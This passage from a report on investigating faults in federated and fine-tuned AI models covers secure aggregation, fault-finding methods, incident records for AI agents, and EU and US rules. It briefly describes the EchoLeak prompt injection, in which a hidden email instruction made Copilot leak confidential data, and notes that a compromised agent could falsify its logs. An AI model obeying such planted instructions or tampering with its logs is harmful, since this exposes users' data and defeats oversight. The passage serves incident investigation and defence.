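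Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the updates from A, B and C are 4, 5 and 30, and the random numbers are 17 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 25 for B and C:

| Hospital | Real update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 17 + 8 = 29 |
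| B | 5 | 5 − 17 + 25 = 13 |
| C | 30 | 30 − 8 − 25 = −3 |
| Sum | 39 | 39 |

The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server gets the correct total. C's update is six times as large as anyone else's, but the server can't detect this. The full protocol also makes every masked number look random and still works if up to a third of participants drop out. With 1,024 participants and about a million numbers in each update, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

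*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, says that secure aggregation is optional and that the computation it requires grows with the number of users, which limits each group to hundreds. Projects with the most sensitive data have the most reason to use it, but they then lose the evidence they would need to investigate a failure. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), a study on recordings of brain activity, protects the updates but does not address participants who corrupt the model.

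Secure aggregation leaks some information about participants, which helps an investigator but weakens their privacy. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) ranked participants by the quality of their data despite secure aggregation, and used the ranking to detect misbehaviour. Their experiments were in image recognition.

The server can also still retrain without a suspect, the most conclusive test of training data, because this needs only the sums of the hospitals' updates. But the test can reveal an individual hospital's update, which the summing was meant to hide. If the server runs the same round with and without hospital C, it gets 39 and 9, and subtracting them gives C's update of 30. In practice, random variation in training would make this figure inexact, but the hospitals should still agree to such a test beforehand.

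### Compromises and their costs

One compromise is to reveal sums for small, overlapping groups. For example, nine hospitals could be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with each row and each column forming a group. The server sees six group sums and tests the model that each one produces. If only the models from the second row and the third column do badly, the suspect is the hospital in both groups. If two hospitals in different rows and columns are faulty, the models from two rows and two columns do badly, which leaves four suspects.

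*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses a more efficient arrangement of 15 participants in eight overlapping groups of four, and calculates which participants are most likely to be faulty. In one test, five of the 15 had labelled horses as deer. Without any defence, the shared model mistook 38.4% of horses for deer. After one version of FedGT removed the participants it identified as faulty, this fell to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% achieved by removing exactly the right five. However, overall accuracy also fell, from 78.1% with no defence to 76.5%.

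FedGT reduces privacy because it hides each participant in a group of four instead of 15. The test round takes about twice as much communication as an ordinary protected round. In these experiments, the server also needed 100 correctly labelled examples that resembled the participants' data, which a hospital network might have trouble collecting.

The newest compromise, from November 2026, keeps both the updates and the participants' names hidden until there are repeated faults. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) splits each update between two servers, which can together check that the update isn't too large, although neither can read it. A public log records a fault if an update fails the check or a participant submits twice in a round. One committee can link faults by the same unknown participant. A second committee can help reveal who it is, but only after a set number of linked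 faults. This protects a participant who accidentally sends one oversized update.

VeilFL's calculations take only a few milliseconds per update, but the scheme requires two independent servers that follow the protocol and don't share what they receive. It checks only an update's size, measured as the sum of the squares of its numbers. With a limit of 30, the update (3, 4) passes because 9 + 16 = 25. The update (−3, −4) also passes, although it pushes the model in the opposite direction. Mishra and colleagues exclude harmful updates within the limit from their guarantees, and a hospital with wrong labels could easily send one.

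| Approach | What the server learns | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No secure aggregation | Every participant's update | Depends on the method the investigator uses |
| Overlapping groups | Sums for groups of four | May remove sound participants |
| Size check with delayed identification | The total, and which updates were too large | Misses harmful updates of normal size |
| Generated examples | Artificial examples typical of a group | Does not name a participant |

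### What carries over to separately adapted copies

A developer that hosts separately adapted copies already has each copy's weights and doesn't need to average them, so secure aggregation doesn't stop it from inspecting each copy. It could compare the copies' neurons as FedDebug does, since they all come from the same parent. But federated participants restart from the same model in every round, which keeps their neurons comparable. Copies that have trained separately for a year may have drifted much further apart. For a language model, the developer would also need suitable prompts, because FedDebug's random images have no obvious equivalent in text.

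TraceFL's calculation doesn't apply to a hospital's own copy, because it depends on the weights being an average of several participants' weights, and that copy contains only one hospital's training. The calculation would be useful if a developer merged adapters from several hospitals by averaging their weight changes.

A customer that can't share its records could send the developer generated examples instead. A hospital could train a generator on the cases its copy gets wrong, check that the output doesn't reproduce real patients, and send that. It also helps to save every version of the adapter, as FedDebug does with every training round, because a site can then go back to the last sound version and retrain from there.

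### When an unusual site is right

FedDebug looks for the participant that differs most from the others, so it relies on most participants being sound. If nine adult hospitals and one children's hospital train a model together, the children's hospital may look faulty because its patients are different. The sepsis results showed how much patients can vary even between adult hospitals. If seven of the ten hospitals use the same faulty input mapping, the three sound ones will look faulty instead.

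FedGT tests whether a group's model works well, but it has a similar problem. When Xhemrishi and colleagues tried it on images of skin lesions from several sources, it flagged some participants whose data was honest but unusual. Removing them sometimes improved the shared model's performance on the test images, but in other cases it did harm. When five of 15 participants labelled melanomas as moles, the version of FedGT that had worked well on horses reduced the mislabelling but lowered the average accuracy across diagnoses to 54.9%, from 60.3% with no defence.

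An average score can also hide harm to a small group of patients. If the test images include few children, removing the children's hospital may raise the score while making the model worse for children. Before excluding a suspected hospital, the server should therefore have it test the shared model on its own patients' data, with and without its own contribution. The hospital can do this privately and report only the results. If the model performs much worse on that data without the hospital's contribution, the hospital may be adding something that the others can't. Someone there still has to check the labels, because a hospital with systematically wrong labels would also get a better score from a model that had learned its mistakes. If the labels are sound, a personalised model would let the hospital keep what it has learned without changing everyone else's model.

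## Incident records and the duties of developer and customer

Every method described so far depends on records, such as the complete input, the training file or the version of the adapter. The developer and the customer usually hold different parts of this evidence, and some of it disappears within weeks. They therefore need to agree, before an incident, on who keeps which records, for how long, and who may see them.

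### Three kinds of cause and three kinds of evidence

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to work out why an AI agent caused harm. An agent carries out tasks by using tools, such as a browser or a database, and most current agents are built on language models. Aviation investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Ezell and colleagues do the same, and sort the causes into three kinds:

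- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include the training data, the training methods, the system instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the occasion, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are the agent's visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing an action or carrying it out. The term doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

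Some system factors in a fine-tuned copy come from the developer and others from the customer, so an investigator has to record the source of each one.

The evidence also falls into three groups. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffolding. System documentation and access cover versions, settings, change logs and, in serious cases, the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what it returned and what state it was in.

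Ezell and colleagues match each item in an incident record to the causes it can reveal. A user's prompt helps only with contextual factors, and a change log only with system factors. The model's written reasoning, its actions and their timestamps help with both of these and with cognitive errors. If nobody saved them, an investigator can look for a cognitive error only by running the agent again. Written reasoning can only suggest a cause, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

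The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers reported in 2025, shows how little an outsider can establish without logs. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe the attack but don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request, or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two faults might need different repairs, and an investigator could tell which occurred only from Copilot's logs and reasoning.

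### A wrong dose in a discharge letter

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model to draft discharge letters. The copy runs on a cloud company's servers, using scaffolding that a software firm wrote. It looks up doses in a commercial drug database and keeps notes about each ward in a memory file. One letter tells a patient to take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, every day instead of once a week, and the patient becomes seriously ill.

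| Evidence | Who holds it | What stays unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's request and the patient's record | Hospital | Was the mistake already in the input? |
| System instructions and memory file | Hospital | Did a standing instruction or an old note cause it? |
| Reasoning, actions and output | Hospital or cloud company, if either logs them | Did the agent look up the dose, and where did "every day" first appear? |
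| Scaffolding logs | Hospital, in a format the software firm understands | Did the model receive the database's full reply? |
| Version of the database and its reply | Hospital and database company | Was the reply wrong? |
| Adapter, settings and server records | Cloud company | Which copy wrote the letter? |
| Fine-tuning examples | Hospital | Did local training teach the mistake? |
| The parent's change log and known faults | Developer | Could other customers' copies do the same? |

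The database company's log shows that the reply was "once a week", so the database was right. The scaffolding log shows that the whole reply reached the model. In its reasoning, the agent mentions the ward's daily routine, which is in the memory file but not in the request or the patient's record. The investigator reruns the request without the note about the routine, and the dose is correct every time.

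If the hospital had saved only the doctor's request and the letter, the investigator might have rerun the request with an empty memory file, got the right dose and called the failure random. If the hospital had kept everything except the fine-tuning examples, nobody could have checked whether training had made the copy rely on its notes rather than the database.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report give the exact version of the model and system, settings that are harmless to disclose, such as the temperature, basic facts about the tools, and a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and show them to investigators on request. They would keep logs from risky uses, such as financial decisions, for longer, even if nobody had reported a problem.

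In 2025, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. But Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. These customers depend on their own logs, as do customers using the Bedrock models for which Amazon retains nothing.

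### Recording the whole sequence

The wrong dose in the example came from a note that someone or something had added earlier. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to propose reporting an agent incident as a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions that led to it. They wrote the proposal for security incidents, such as attacks on an agent, but suggest that the description of the agent could serve for other incidents too. For the discharge letter, the trajectory might be:

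| Date | What happened | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A nurse tells the agent that arthritis patients take their tablets at breakfast | Message and the nurse's identity |
| 20 April | The agent shortens its notes to "arthritis tablets: daily" | Memory before and after |
| 12 November | The agent reads both the note and the database's "once a week" | Full context |
| 12 November | The agent writes "every day" | Reasoning and output |
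| 12 November | A doctor approves the letter without changing it | Approval log |

If the hospital deletes its logs after six months, the records from March and April are gone by November. The investigator can see the note but can't tell whether it came from a nurse, a malicious document or the agent's own summarising.

Pustozerova and colleagues would also record both what the design allowed and what happened. For example, the design might require a doctor to approve every letter, while the log shows approvals after two seconds. They would do the same for tools and for the other agents involved. They would also record the chain of delegation, which shows who started the task and whose permissions each agent used.

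Several problems with keeping incident records remain unsolved. The context, all the text the model can process at a given step, may exist only briefly, so it has to be saved at the time and protected from tampering. Saving it at every step takes a lot of storage. A memory file that the agent can edit needs either a complete copy or a record of every change. Nobody knows how far back the record should go, since a harmful note in the file can go unused for months. An agent that an attacker controls may also falsify its own logs, which is a reason to have separate software write them.

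The evidence is also scattered across organisations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11 AI companies' published safety frameworks, which found explicit measures for "downstream attribution" at only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's measure is a watermark that identifies AI-made output, and Microsoft's is a set of monitoring tools for customers' applications. Neither is described as a way to identify one customer's copy of a model. The survey covered only public documents, so the companies may do more internally.

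Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether the same failure in many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many. For a fleet, it would help to file one report per affected site, with the hash of that site's manifest, and link the reports under a shared number. The European Commission's draft form has fields for a product's serial or batch number and software version, but these may be identical for copies with different adapters.

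### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or puts its name on one, and a deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a finished system is a deployer. The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of them in July 2026. As of December 2026, the dates are:

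| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification, logging and responsibility for modified systems, for listed uses such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 already applies, but it probably has little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define these don't apply until the later dates. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. New units of an existing model share the exemption if the design is unchanged. The amendments leave open whether retraining a copy for one hospital counts as a design change.

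Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify log fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. A hospital could therefore comply and still lack the evidence in the example.

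Serious incidents include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. It can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider.

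Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Investigators should therefore swap parts in a test copy, not in the live system. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the manufacturer reports injuries under the EU's medical-device rules.

If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose before it harms anyone, Article 73 doesn't require anyone to report it, because no serious incident has occurred. The developer may therefore never learn of a fault that could injure a patient elsewhere.

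**Modified systems.** Under Article 25, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a "substantial modification" to the system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. Fine-tuning is therefore not always substantial. But a hospital that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk medical device becomes the provider because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, even if it doesn't change the weights.

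The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but under the European Union's July amendments it must still supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where the new provider needs these to comply. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a developer could do with one sentence in its terms. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That rule exempts suppliers of some free, open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

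The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a customer as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a hospital's adapter would take far less. The hospital could therefore be responsible for the system while the developer remains responsible for the model inside it.

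This split also affects who investigates. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it can order companies to keep data and give access. It does not supervise AI in medical devices, and national authorities normally supervise systems that a customer has built on another company's model. If one faulty parent model harmed patients in five countries, five authorities might each receive reports of what looked like an isolated local failure.

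### Planned changes to US medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, US law has let it have future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance, first finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts for AI devices:

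1. A description of the planned modifications, which should be few and specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for making each one, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The guidance allows for site-specific changes. The manufacturer should specify whether each modification will be the same on every device or differ between them, for example to suit one hospital's patients. A hypothetical plan for an X-ray model might let the manufacturer retrain it for each hospital on at least 2,000 local images. The manufacturer could release a copy only if it found at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a separate set of local images and did no worse than the parent model. The plan would not cover adding a new disease or a hospital's own experiments with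 the weights.

The FDA can also require a plan to include notification if the device doesn't work as intended after a change. The most useful result for an investigator is a test record for every site's copy. If the X-ray model failed at one hospital, that record would show whether the copy had passed its tests, and on which data. It would also provide the comparison with the parent that nobody made for the sepsis model. Even with a plan in place, US hospitals must still notify both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused a death.

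Under EU law, changes to a high-risk AI system that keeps learning after its release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. A developer that describes local retraining in advance can therefore remain the provider, but a customer that makes changes beyond that description may become the provider instead.

### The dispute over customers' logs

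Developers have a strong reason to ask for telemetry, because too few failures occur at one site to reveal a pattern. Suppose a fault affects one letter in 10,000 and each hospital produces 500 letters a week. One hospital would encounter the fault about once every 20 weeks, while 200 hospitals would encounter it ten times a week. A developer receiving all the reports could warn the other sites within days. Developers also need detailed reports. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from examining most of the failing conversations.

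Customers have good reasons not to share incident records. A hospital owes its patients confidentiality, and removing names may not be enough to protect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. Logs can also reveal how a company works, sometimes to a developer that sells competing products. The law on liability is unclear, so detailed records of a failure may help someone sue the company that kept them. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker could cause an incident at a competitor so that the resulting report would expose the competitor's secrets.

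Developers withhold information too. Ezell and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to publish what their internal investigations find. A customer that gives the developer its logs may therefore learn nothing about the same fault at other sites.

The conflict arises in only a few cases. A developer can look for patterns in manifests and short failure labels, much as Microsoft did with crash labels, and ask for the text of a request only when it examines a case further. Even in those cases, the hospital can often replace the patient's details with invented ones and check that the failure still occurs.

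This doesn't work for every fault. If a failure depends on a rare combination of illnesses that would identify the patient, or on a memory file built up over months, somebody has to see the original.

### Logs that stay closed until an incident

The hospital can keep the complete log itself and open it only after an incident. The developer might worry that the hospital could edit the log first, but hashes can reveal this:

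1. For each request i, the hospital's software saves the full entry eᵢ and a random number rᵢ.
2. It calculates a hash from the entry, the random number and the previous hash: hᵢ = H(eᵢ, rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).
3. It immediately sends hᵢ to the developer or a neutral third party, with the time and the hash of the manifest.
4. After an incident, the hospital gives the investigator the entry and the random number. The investigator calculates the hash again and compares it with the one sent at the time.

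If the hospital has changed the entry, the hashes won't match. Because each hash depends on the one before, the hospital can't later remove or insert an entry without anyone noticing. The random number prevents the developer from guessing what an entry says. Without it, a developer that knew an entry contained one of 1,000 possible doses in a standard sentence could hash all 1,000 versions and see which one matched. The hospital can also delete a patient's entry when privacy law requires it, since the remaining hashes can still be used to check the other entries.

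The method can't show that an entry was accurate when the software wrote it, and it can't force the hospital to open the log. The contract has to specify which events require the hospital to open the log, who may read it and how long the hospital must keep it. The hospital should also suspend deletion as soon as it receives a complaint.

An independent investigator can reduce the conflict further. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure access for investigators, either on their own premises or through a special connection to the model. The investigator could read the patient's record at the hospital, test the exact model version through the developer's connection, and tell both sides only what caused the failure and which other copies might share it. A contract could combine these arrangements:

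| When | The customer provides | The developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Routinely | Manifest hashes, log hashes and failure labels | Change logs and known faults in the parent |
| After a complaint | An altered input that still causes the failure, and the relevant settings | Results of the same input on the parent and other versions |
| After serious harm | The complete log, to an independent investigator | Access to the exact model version, for the same investigator |

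The developer can compare the sites only if it can match each manifest hash to the parts it stands for. Small customers may be unable to afford an investigator, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to do the work themselves.

Fear of blame could still discourage reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the law provides for both mandatory and voluntary reports, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects people who report from punishment. A similar rule for AI could cover near misses, such as the wrong dose that a pharmacist caught. The published version might give only categories, such as "wrong dose, fine-tuned copy, memory fault". Each category would have to be broad enough to fit several hospitals, or readers could work out which hospital had filed the report.
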